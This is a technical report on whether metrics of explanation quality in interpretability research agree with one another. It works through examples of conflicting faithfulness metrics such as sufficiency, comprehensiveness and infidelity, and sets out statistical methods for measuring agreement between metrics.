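# Whether metrics of explanation quality agree with one another, and how to test it

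## What explanation metrics score, and what agreement between them means

Interpretability research, which many papers call explainable AI or XAI, tries to find out why AI models behave as they do. A neural network computes an output from an input using millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell why it gave that output just by looking at the numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, meaning any accounts of why a model did what it did.

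Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that the correct explanation of a neural network's decision is generally unknown, and that only someone with perfect knowledge of the model could write it down. Because researchers generally can't compare an explanation with the correct one, they choose a property that a good explanation should have (a criterion) and devise a procedure that scores an explanation, or a method that produces explanations, for that property (a metric). Any criterion can be measured in more than one way, and Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that several metrics may target the same property and still lead to different conclusions. This raises the question of whether two metrics agree when they score the same explanations.

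### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature of the input an importance score. If a model turns down a loan application, the attribution might rank a past bankruptcy first, ahead of salary and credit score. For images, the features are pixels, and people usually call the attribution a saliency map.

Other explanations describe parts of the model's interior. For example, a single neuron might be described as "active on the names of capital cities". Such descriptions are hard to write when a neuron responds to several unrelated things, as many do. This is one reason researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit in the dictionary is called a latent and can be described in words, just as a neuron can.

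A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, gives the induction circuit as an example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small language model predicts C because one component copies information about each symbol to the next position and another uses that information to find what followed B earlier.

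Finally, an explanation can be written reasoning, such as the steps a chatbot sets out before it answers an arithmetic question. The model may write this text along with its answer or afterwards, and sometimes a separate model writes it.

### Criteria and typical metrics

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical metric for saliency maps, which alters pixels one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks as most important, and records how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. A steeper fall gives a higher score. For circuits, the equivalent metric overwrites the activity of everything outside the circuit with neutral values and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

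An explanation is robust if it barely changes when the input barely changes and the model's output stays the same. The usual metric is the distance between the explanations computed before and after adding a little noise to the input.

Many metrics score simplicity, because people can take in only so much information. They give a higher score to an attribution that concentrates importance on a few features than to one that spreads it over hundreds.

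Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. A common metric measures the overlap between the region a saliency map highlights and the region a human annotator marked as relevant. Plausibility and faithfulness can easily differ. If a model recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly against an annotator's outline of the ship.

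Usefulness is whether people can do something better with the explanation than without it. In a simple test from Barez and colleagues, people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and the score is their accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. The usual metric for descriptions of neurons and latents, the automated interpretability score, is similar but uses a language model instead of people. The language model reads the description and predicts when the neuron or latent is active, and the score measures how well it predicts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares three of the versions in use, called simulation, detection and fuzzing.

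Metrics for different criteria won't necessarily agree. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a method that returns the same concept as its explanation for every input. The method is perfectly stable and very simple, but almost certainly unfaithful, because it ignores whatever is particular to the input. If a robustness metric ranks this method first and a faithfulness metric ranks it last, both may be working properly. It is more worrying when one faithfulness metric ranks a method first and another ranks it last, because readers will assume from the shared label that both measure the same thing.

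Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed the literature up to January 2025 for metrics that a computer can run without human participants, and found 362 publications that each proposed a metric or a variant of one. Together these contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers sorted into 41 groups by how they work. More groups target faithfulness (which the review calls "fidelity") than any other property, with 18 targeting it directly and three more in part. The biggest group, which compares explanations with an answer that is known or annotated in advance, draws on 119 publications, while half of the groups draw on five or fewer. Of the 41 groups, 25 can score feature attributions, but the reviewers found only two that anyone had used on explanations in natural language, and judged another 15 adaptable in principle.

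These figures count proposals, so they don't show how often anyone uses a given metric. They show that a researcher who wants to measure faithfulness has to choose among metrics, and the review found few with a clear threshold for a good score. The review did not test whether the metrics agree, and lists that as future work. Inconsistent terminology makes the choice harder. Gipiškis and Kurasova, who reviewed eleven surveys of such metrics, report that papers use one name for different procedures and different names for one property, so readers learn little from a claim to have measured faithfulness unless they know which procedure was used.

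### Disagreement between methods and disagreement between metrics

Whether explanation methods agree with one another is a different question from whether the metrics that score explanations agree. The two get mixed up partly because "the disagreement problem" has become the standard name for only the first. The name comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 (84%) said that they often met methods that gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another counted it as a reason against. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used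 an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces such conflicts to differences in how methods treat the features left out of a calculation and how they divide effects that several features produce jointly. Methods that differ in these choices are in effect measuring slightly different things about the model, so a conflict need not mean that a method is broken.

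The other question is whether the metrics that judge explanations agree. Hedström and colleagues illustrate it with a network they trained to recognise handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. They explained its predictions with three attribution methods and scored the explanations with different faithfulness metrics. One method, Gradient, ranked first on one metric and last on another.

Whether explanation methods agree and whether metrics agree are connected questions, since metrics are supposed to settle conflicts between methods, and Krishna and colleagues end by calling for better metrics. But the answers are independent. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of a loan denial while every metric agrees on which is better. The conflict between methods is then harmless, because the scores can resolve it. If the metrics also conflict, scoring the explanations only replaces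 a dispute over methods with one over metrics. The rest of this report is about conflict between metrics.

### Three senses of agreement

Two metrics can agree in at least three senses. Agreement in scores means that, across one method's explanations for many inputs, those that score higher on one metric also score higher on the other. Agreement in order means that both metrics rank methods the same way by average score. Agreement on the winner means only that the same method comes first on both.

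An invented example shows how much these can differ. Four methods, A to D, each explain a model's output on three inputs, and two metrics, P and Q, score every explanation out of ten.

| Method | P on inputs 1, 2, 3 | Average of P | Q on inputs 1, 2, 3 | Average of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |
| B | 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| C | 6, 5, 1 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| D | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

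By average score, P ranks the methods A, B, C, D and Q ranks them B, A, C, D. The metrics order five of the six pairs of methods the same way but differ on which method ranks first. Within every method, P's scores fall from input 1 to input 3 while Q's rise. Someone who used P to pick the most trustworthy of method A's three explanations would therefore choose the one that Q scores lowest.

Two metrics can just as easily rank the same method first and agree on little else. If Q had produced the order A, D, C, B, both metrics would rank A first but order the other three methods in exactly opposite ways. Agreement on the top method is also fragile when the leaders are close, as A and B are in the table. A small change in either average could swap them, and the swap would mean little.

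People who evaluate machine translation have made a similar distinction for years. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) separates segment-level evaluation, which assesses individual translations, from system-level evaluation, which compares whole translation systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) collects studies of automatic text metrics in which the two levels gave different results. In one of them, the metrics were better at comparing systems than at judging sentences. These studies compared metrics with human ratings of text, so they are not direct evidence about explanations. But the arithmetic is the same, so a strong correlation between averages does not guarantee a strong correlation between scores for individual items.

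Studies of explanation metrics have used more than one of these senses, usually calling each of them "agreement". *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, tests whether metrics rank methods the same way, which is agreement in order. Tomsett and colleagues tested agreement in scores by correlating the scores that different metrics gave to saliency maps from the same method. They argued that the difference matters because metrics at the time were built to assess a method as a whole, whereas a person who has to act on a model's output often wants to know whether a particular explanation is good. A loan officer deciding on one application needs agreement in scores, while agreement on the winner may be enough for a team that wants to choose one method and install it.

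### What depends on agreement

Suppose that method B in the table is new and that its inventors report Q, while the inventors of A report P. Each paper can then claim the best method without reporting a false number. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, observe that many metrics first appeared as by-products of a new explanation method, in papers that used them to demonstrate the method's advantages. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report results on every dimension of quality instead of only the favourable ones, and Gipiškis and Kurasova found that papers rarely acknowledge or interpret conflicts between metrics. One remedy is to compute many metrics, as *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) does when it ranks methods by all the metrics it has for each criterion. This stops researchers from choosing only the metrics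 that favour their method, but it doesn't by itself make the combined ranking meaningful, because an average over metrics that measure different things may not measure anything in particular. This is presumably why the same benchmark also reports how far its metrics agree.

A second reason, unrelated to self-serving choices, is that most metrics are proxies, which researchers use in place of measures that take more time, money or computation. Tomsett and colleagues left out a metric that retrains the model after deleting the supposedly important pixels, partly because retraining takes so much computation. Studies with human participants are also slow and expensive. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, replace the person who predicts a model's behaviour from an explanation with a fixed formula, and they acknowledge that the formula measures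 something narrower than human understanding. Such a substitution is reasonable if the proxy agrees with the measure it replaces, but this has to be tested, and sometimes the two disagree. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined explanations that show what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise, and found that most of the automated metrics it tried had almost no correlation with people's overall ratings of quality.

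Reliability is how far a metric repeats its own result when only chance or arbitrary choices change, and validity is how far it measures the criterion it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a saliency metric has to be reliable to be valid, but that being reliable isn't enough to make it valid. A meta-evaluation is an experiment that tests a metric rather than an explanation. Hedström and colleagues, who describe it as "the process of evaluating the evaluation method", argue that reliability is easier to test than validity, since anyone can repeat a measurement, whereas a test of validity needs some independent knowledge of which explanation is better.

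## Why two metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders

Two faithfulness metrics can disagree because of noise or badly chosen settings. They can also disagree even when both are computed exactly, because their formulas measure different things. A model with three inputs is enough to show this.

### Keeping features and removing them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, proposed two metrics that later papers have taken up. Both score a rationale, which is a set of input features picked out as the reasons for an output, with no number attached to each feature. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives its answer on input x (usually a probability), and let R be the rationale. Then:

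sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency tests whether the model can reach its answer from R alone, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model loses confidence without R, so a high value is good. Some papers depart from these directions. For example, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses a rescaled sufficiency for which higher is better.

 

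Now suppose that a model computes

s = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

and that the input is (1, 1, 1), so s = 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. One explanation names x1 as the reason for the score and another names x3.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
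| x1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency ranks x1 first and comprehensiveness ranks x3 first because x1 and x2 are redundant. On its own, x1 brings the score most of the way to 0.9, but removing it doesn't lower the score, because x2 has the same effect.

The same conflict arises with longer explanations, so it can't be blamed on the explanation leaving out x2. Naming x1 and x2 gives a sufficiency of 0.2 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6, while naming x1 and x3 gives 0 and 0.2. Sufficiency therefore ranks x1 and x3 first, while comprehensiveness ranks x1 and x2 first.

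The conflict could not arise if the model added up a separate contribution from each feature. Each contribution would count towards comprehensiveness if R included the feature and towards sufficiency if R left it out. The two values would always add up to the same total, the gap between s(x) and the score with all features removed, so a rationale with higher comprehensiveness would have to have lower (better) sufficiency. In the example, that total is 0.8. The values for x3, which acts independently of the other features, add up to 0.8, but those for x1 add up to only 0.2 because neither metric counts the 0.6 that x1 shares with x2.

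Features that work only in combination have the reverse effect. If the formula had min(x1, x2) instead of max(x1, x2), x1 would have a sufficiency of 0.8 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6, while the values for x3 would stay the same. Sufficiency would then rank x3 first, and comprehensiveness would rank x1 first.

Redundancy also matters in image models. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on inputs containing two patches, either of which was enough for the full output. Methods were supposed to credit both patches, but Extremal Perturbation tended to credit only one. A rationale consisting of that patch would have perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness.

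*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats the problem more generally. It calls a set of features sufficient if keeping the set roughly preserves the model's output, and necessary if removing the set brings the output close to its average over some reference inputs. A small sufficient set can fail to be necessary when important features remain outside it. To address this, the paper searches for a set that minimises a weighted sum of the errors in sufficiency and necessity. This works, but the explanation may have to include more features, and someone must still choose the weight.

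DeYoung and colleagues' own results contain a mild case of the conflict. They compared attributions based on gradients with those based on attention weights on seven datasets. Gradients scored better on comprehensiveness for all seven, but attention scored better on sufficiency for five. The sufficiency gaps on those five were 0.015 or less, so chance may explain some of them. Both metrics ranked a third method, LIME, first on the same six datasets and gradients first on the seventh.

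### Metrics for attributions with numbers

Because a feature attribution consists of numbers, a metric can test these as well as the choice of features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity. Let φ be the list of importance scores and let I be a perturbation, meaning the amounts to subtract from each feature. Then:

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

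The product φ·I is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the rest is the change that actually happens. Lower is better.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, used a correlation instead. Their metric, usually called faithfulness correlation, takes subsets S of a fixed size and replaces the features in each subset with baseline values:

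faithfulness correlation = correlation, over subsets S, between the sum of φ in S and s(x) − s(x with S at baseline)

Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the changes in model output that the importance scores predict and the changes that actually occur, so higher is better. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. Multiplying every importance score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but can make infidelity far worse, because the predicted changes become ten times larger. An accurate but badly scaled attribution can therefore rank above a slightly inaccurate one on correlation and below it on infidelity.

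Changing the perturbation can reverse even a single metric's ranking. For the model above, attribution A is (0, 0, 0.2) and gives each feature the drop in score from removing it alone. Attribution B is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and splits the shared 0.6 equally between x1 and x2.

| Metric and perturbation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.06 |
| Infidelity, removing all three together | 0.36 | 0 |
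| Faithfulness correlation, removing one feature at a time | 1 | −1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, removing two features at a time | −1 | 1 |

The correlations are this extreme only because three features allow so few subsets, but Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbation. For tiny changes to single features, it is the gradient. For removing single features, it is the drop in score, as in A. For removing subsets with a particular weighting, it is the Shapley value, which splits joint effects between features by averaging over every order in which they could be added. Here, the Shapley value gives B. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method scores best.

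### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define this kind of conflict in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score, one input and one pair of explanations, each metric ranks a different explanation strictly higher. The table for x1 and x3 shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness meet this definition.

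Their own proof also covers infidelity. It compares three attributions for a model with four on/off features. The two highest-scoring features in each attribution serve as that attribution's rationale. Each metric ranks a different attribution first. The attribution that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature has an infidelity of zero, yet comes last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Turning a feature on never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on a model that behaves strangely.

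Rank non-equivalence is a weak property, because a single case is enough to establish it. Two metrics could reverse one in a million pairs of explanations and agree on the rest. The proof shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but how often the metrics disagree on real models has to be measured.

### Three choices inside a metric

To find out where metrics part ways, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to aggregate the assessments into one number. They call a particular set of choices a specification. Their rewritten version of a metric has to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does, so the rewriting can't introduce disagreements of its own. They rewrote eight metrics in this way, including these five:

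| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs altered by random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted change, counted against the explanation | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random subsets of a fixed size at baseline | Drop in score, paired with the sum of importance scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Drop in score, counted in favour | One comparison only |
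| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more of the top-ranked features altered | Drop in score, counted in favour | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop in score, counted against | One comparison only |

The area over the perturbation curve is a formal version of the pixel-removal metric for saliency maps. It measures each drop in the model's output the same way comprehensiveness does, so the two metrics differ only in which inputs they compare. An attribution that ranks the right five features in the wrong order can score well on comprehensiveness with a five-feature rationale but badly on the area over the curve.

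The prediction gap on important features, also among the eight, makes a similar comparison but counts any change in the model's score when the top features are altered, whether up or down. Suppose an explanation of a loan denial names the applicant's high salary, which counted against the denial. Removing the salary makes denial more likely, so the explanation does worse on comprehensiveness. It does better on the prediction gap because the salary did affect the model.

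Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can sometimes divide a metric into the three parts in more than one way. The scheme leaves out metrics that retrain the model and covers only attributions and rationales, though researchers who test circuits face a similar choice when they decide what to substitute for the components outside the circuit.

### Three sources of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two metrics called "faithfulness" might disagree. First, researchers may hold rival concepts. One may consider an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation uses the things it names, and another may consider it faithful if removing those things lowers the score. Second, researchers may share an incomplete concept but specify it differently. Third, they may agree on what they want to measure but use different indicators, each with its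 own errors.

They argue that most of the disagreement among their eight metrics comes from different specifications. All eight are calculated from the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, which suggests that they measure the same concept. Each rewritten metric reproduces its original exactly, so the metrics differ in the quantities they define rather than in how well they estimate one quantity.

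Both points are weaker than they look. The scheme allows only metrics that compare scores on inputs, so a metric based on a rival concept, such as one about internal computation, could not have appeared in the table. And a quantity with an exact definition can still be an indicator of something else. The height of a mercury column and the electrical resistance of a wire are different, exactly defined quantities, yet engineers use both to measure temperature.

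Their other argument is more convincing and doesn't depend on the table. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a bare list of features doesn't. A reader can take "x1" to mean that x1 is enough for most of the score, which is true in the example, or that the score depends on x1, which is false. A more precise measurement wouldn't settle which of the two was meant. Temperature is different, because physicists have a definition of it that doesn't depend on any particular thermometer.

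One way to tell whether a choice belongs to the specification or is only a source of error is to ask whether it would still matter to researchers with unlimited data and computing power. Bhatt and colleagues estimate faithfulness correlation from a random sample of subsets and note that the estimate may be inaccurate. More computation would remove that error, so it is a problem with the indicator. The choice between altering one feature at a time and altering two would still matter, so it belongs to the specification.

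The baseline that replaces a removed feature is harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that it could fall on either side. If features in the three-feature model can also take values between 0 and 1, their training averages might be 0.9 for x1, 0.9 for x2 and 0 for x3. Replacing removed features with these averages instead of zeros leaves the sufficiency of x1 at 0.2 but lowers that of x3 from 0.6 to 0.06. Sufficiency then ranks x3 first and no longer conflicts with comprehensiveness.

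Both baselines are reasonable. x1 explains more of the score than any other feature when the input is compared with a blank one, but x3 stands out when the comparison is with a typical input, which already has high values of x1 and x2. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the baseline as part of what an attribution means and ask researchers to report it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes that different treatments of missing features also lead to different versions of the infidelity metric, and that no single definition captures everything about a model's behaviour.

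But a baseline can also be a mistake, depending on what the researcher wants to compare. *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) warns that removing pixels can produce images unlike those the model was trained on, so a change in score may reflect the strangeness of the image rather than the faithfulness of the explanation. Covering an object with a black square is a poor way to test how the model would treat a realistic image without that object. It is not an error if the researcher wants to know how the model responds to black squares, because the square is then part of the question being tested.

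It can be hard to tell whether two metrics measure the same property, even when researchers present them that way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which studies written reasoning, measures a property called necessity in two ways. One metric is the change in a model's answer when its attention to part of the text is blocked. The other uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes. The researchers used an outside criterion to predict how two models would rank. The gradient metric gave the predicted order, and the blocking metric gave the reverse. The researchers made gradients their primary measure, which makes sense if both metrics measure the same property. But a model may respond quite differently to a small change than to a complete block, so the metrics may have been measuring different properties.

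### What to expect from a correlation

If two metrics are based on competing concepts of explanation quality, we have no general reason to expect them to correlate. They may still correlate, for instance because some methods are poor by any standard, but a low correlation wouldn't be evidence against either metric.

If two metrics are different specifications of one concept, the correlation between them depends on the models and explanations tested. For example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness must agree perfectly if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and both metrics remove features in the same way. But they can rank explanations in opposite orders if the model has redundant features.

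If two metrics are indicators of the same target, they ought to correlate, which *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) calls convergent validity. A low correlation then means that at least one of them measures the target badly. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that metrics could disagree about the same explanations and asked which to trust. That question has one answer if the metrics are rival indicators of the same target, but if they define different properties, the answer depends on what the explanation is for.

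### Narrowing the choice for credit denials

Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials to show how a purpose can settle some of these choices. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, which assign each factor, such as credit history, a share of the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant.

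The choice of reference depends partly on the setting. A denial notice explains why the lender rejected an applicant instead of approving them, and is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. Official guidance lists comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score as one acceptable method. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published illustration used a more generally favourable profile.

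The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points of risk but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives both a score of zero, as comprehensiveness did for x1.

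## How to measure the correlation between two metrics

Many of the statistics for measuring how well two metrics agree come from machine translation and summarization. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recounts that the Conference on Machine Translation has tested automatic metrics every year since 2007 by correlating their scores with human ratings of the same translations. When the metrics score explanations, explanation methods correspond to translation systems, and model inputs to sentences. In translation, the human ratings serve as the standard, but neither of two explanation metrics is a standard for the other.

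### The procedure

1. State the claim. Agreement in scores, agreement in order and agreement on the winner each need a different calculation.
2. Fix the items to rank. They can be single explanations, explanation methods or trained SAEs.
3. Score every item with both metrics, using the same model and the same inputs. Otherwise, a difference between inputs can look like a difference between metrics.
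4. Make higher scores better on both metrics. For infidelity, this means multiplying by −1. Without this step, two metrics in perfect agreement can have a correlation of −1.
5. Compute the correlation separately for each dataset and model, then average the results.
6. Report the average with the number of items and an interval that shows how much the result might vary with other inputs or other methods.

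Step 3 has an exception when the items are methods and one metric takes much less work to compute than the other. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) had human ratings for summaries of only 100 articles, but an automatic metric could score summaries of all 11,490 articles in the test set. Averaging the automatic scores over all of them made the confidence intervals around the correlations 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% on another.

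### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the scores that two metrics give item i, let x̄ and ȳ be the averages, and let n be the number of items. Pearson's r measures how close the scores come to a straight-line relationship:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. If no items tie, it simplifies to the following, where dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks:

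rho = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's tau counts pairs of items. Let C be the number of pairs that both metrics order the same way, D the number that they order in opposite ways, and Tx and Ty the numbers of pairs that tie only on x or only on y. The version called tau-b is:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tx)(C + D + Ty)]

The earlier invented example had four methods, A to D, with average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 2 on metric P and 7, 8, 4 and 2 on metric Q.

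| Coefficient | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 21.75 / √(22.75 × 22.75) | 0.96 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 − 6(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / (4 × 15) | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau-b | (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) | 0.67 |

The metrics disagree only about the order of A and B. This hardly lowers r, because A and B have similar scores, but it lowers tau-b by a third of its maximum. Correlations from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same coefficient.

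Pearson's r suits claims about the size of differences, for example that one metric's scores can replace another's after rescaling. But outliers can distort it badly. Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between human ratings and the automatic metric YiSi-2 across 22 English–German translation systems. When they left out two outlying systems, the correlation fell to −0.01.

Spearman's rho depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits metrics whose scores rise together but not in a straight line. An item in last place has the same effect on rho however low its score is. Kendall's tau is easier to interpret, which helps when there are few items. If there are no ties, (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs that both metrics put in the same order, which is five out of six in the example. Translation researchers often report this share directly and call it pairwise accuracy.

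Ties are common in explanation metrics. Comprehensiveness, for instance, can be zero for each of several redundant features. Tau-b allows for ties but gives no credit when both metrics tie the same pair. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates this with six items that have human ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six tied pairs. Yet their tau-b values are 0.78 and 0.77. The paper recommends using the share of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order or both tie, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second. This measure penalises finely graded scores because they rarely tie, so the paper also introduces ties into such scores before comparing them.

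Near-ties, such as A and B in the example, also need care. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, which compares p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. For each pair of systems, the method computes one p-value from each set of scores for the claim that the first system is better. The pair's score is 1 minus the gap between the two p-values, and the method averages this score over all pairs. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, neither set of scores gives much reason to prefer either system, and the pair scores 0.9 instead of counting as a disagreement.

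### Pooled and within-group correlation

Suppose two metrics score three methods on two datasets. On dataset A, the first metric gives the methods 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives them 3, 2 and 1. On dataset B, the first gives 11, 12 and 13, and the second gives 13, 12 and 11. Within each dataset, the metrics rank the methods in opposite orders, so rho is −1.

Pooling the six pairs of scores gives a rho of about 0.54 and a Pearson's r of 0.95, because every method scores higher on B than on A under both metrics. These figures mostly reflect the difference between the datasets, so they don't help someone choose a method for either one.

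Pooling can also hide agreement. When Selbæk and Hammer compared their metric with infidelity, rho was 0.12 for the pooled scores but averaged 0.43 when they ranked methods within each combination of dataset, model and data split.

Even within one dataset, the result depends on the grouping. The invented example gave scores for four methods on three inputs:

| Calculation | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
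| Rank the methods on each input, then average | 0.83 |
| Rank the inputs within each method, then average | −1 |
| Pool all twelve explanations | 0.57 |

The correlation of 0.83 is the relevant one for choosing a method for a particular input, while the correlation of −1 is relevant to deciding which of method A's explanations to trust. The pooled correlation mixes the two comparisons, so it is not much use for either decision.

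When researchers average correlations over groups of items, they usually leave out any group in which a metric gives every item the same score, because the correlation for that group is undefined. Deutsch and colleagues show in *Ties Matter* that someone could exploit this to raise a metric's average correlation. When they sorted a translation metric's scores into a few levels, all the scores tied in some of the groups that were hardest to rank. Those groups dropped out, and the average rose sharply. A study should therefore report how many groups its average includes.

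### Agreement among several metrics

Kendall's W summarises the agreement among m metrics that rank n methods. Add up each method's ranks across the metrics, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

If a third metric ranks the example's methods in the order A, B, D, C, the rank totals are 4, 5, 10 and 11. Their average is 7.5, so S is 37 and W is 0.82.

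W runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated rankings from m metrics give an average W of 1/m, so a W of 0.5 from two metrics means no agreement. The average rho over all pairs of metrics is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.73 in this case. W also doesn't show which metric disagrees. If three metrics give the same order and a fourth reverses it, W is 0.25, which is also the average for four unrelated metrics. It is safer to report the correlation for every pair as well.

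Researchers can also measure how often two metrics rank the same method first. If four methods are evenly matched, two unrelated metrics would agree in about 25% of cases by chance. But if method A wins 90% of cases on each metric, unrelated metrics would agree at least 81% of the time, so 85% agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

### Statistical power with few methods

Four methods have 24 possible orderings, so two unrelated metrics will agree perfectly 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%, so with four methods only perfect agreement is significant. The rho of 0.8 in the example is not, because 4 of the 24 orderings give a rho at least that high. If the researcher would also have counted a perfect reversal as a finding, even perfect agreement is not significant, because its p-value is 2 in 24, or about 8%.

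Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a relationship that exists. Suppose two metrics are related closely enough to put four methods in the same order half the time. A study of four methods would then miss the relationship half the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence against a relationship. A fifth method helps considerably, because perfect agreement then has a p-value of 1 in 120, and the result stays significant even if the metrics order two neighbouring methods differently.

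Translation research shows how unstable a correlation across four items can be. For German–English, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU, a metric that counts phrases shared with a human translation, correlated perfectly with human ratings across the systems ranked second to fifth. Across the top four systems, three of which are also in the first group, the correlation was −1.

Explaining 10,000 images instead of 100 makes each method's average more precise, but the study still has only four methods. Repeated runs on the same data aren't independent evidence, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged their results to one value per dataset before testing differences.

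### Resampling over inputs and over methods

A bootstrap estimates how much a correlation would vary from study to study. The researcher draws a new sample from the data, allowing repeats, recomputes the correlation, and does this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

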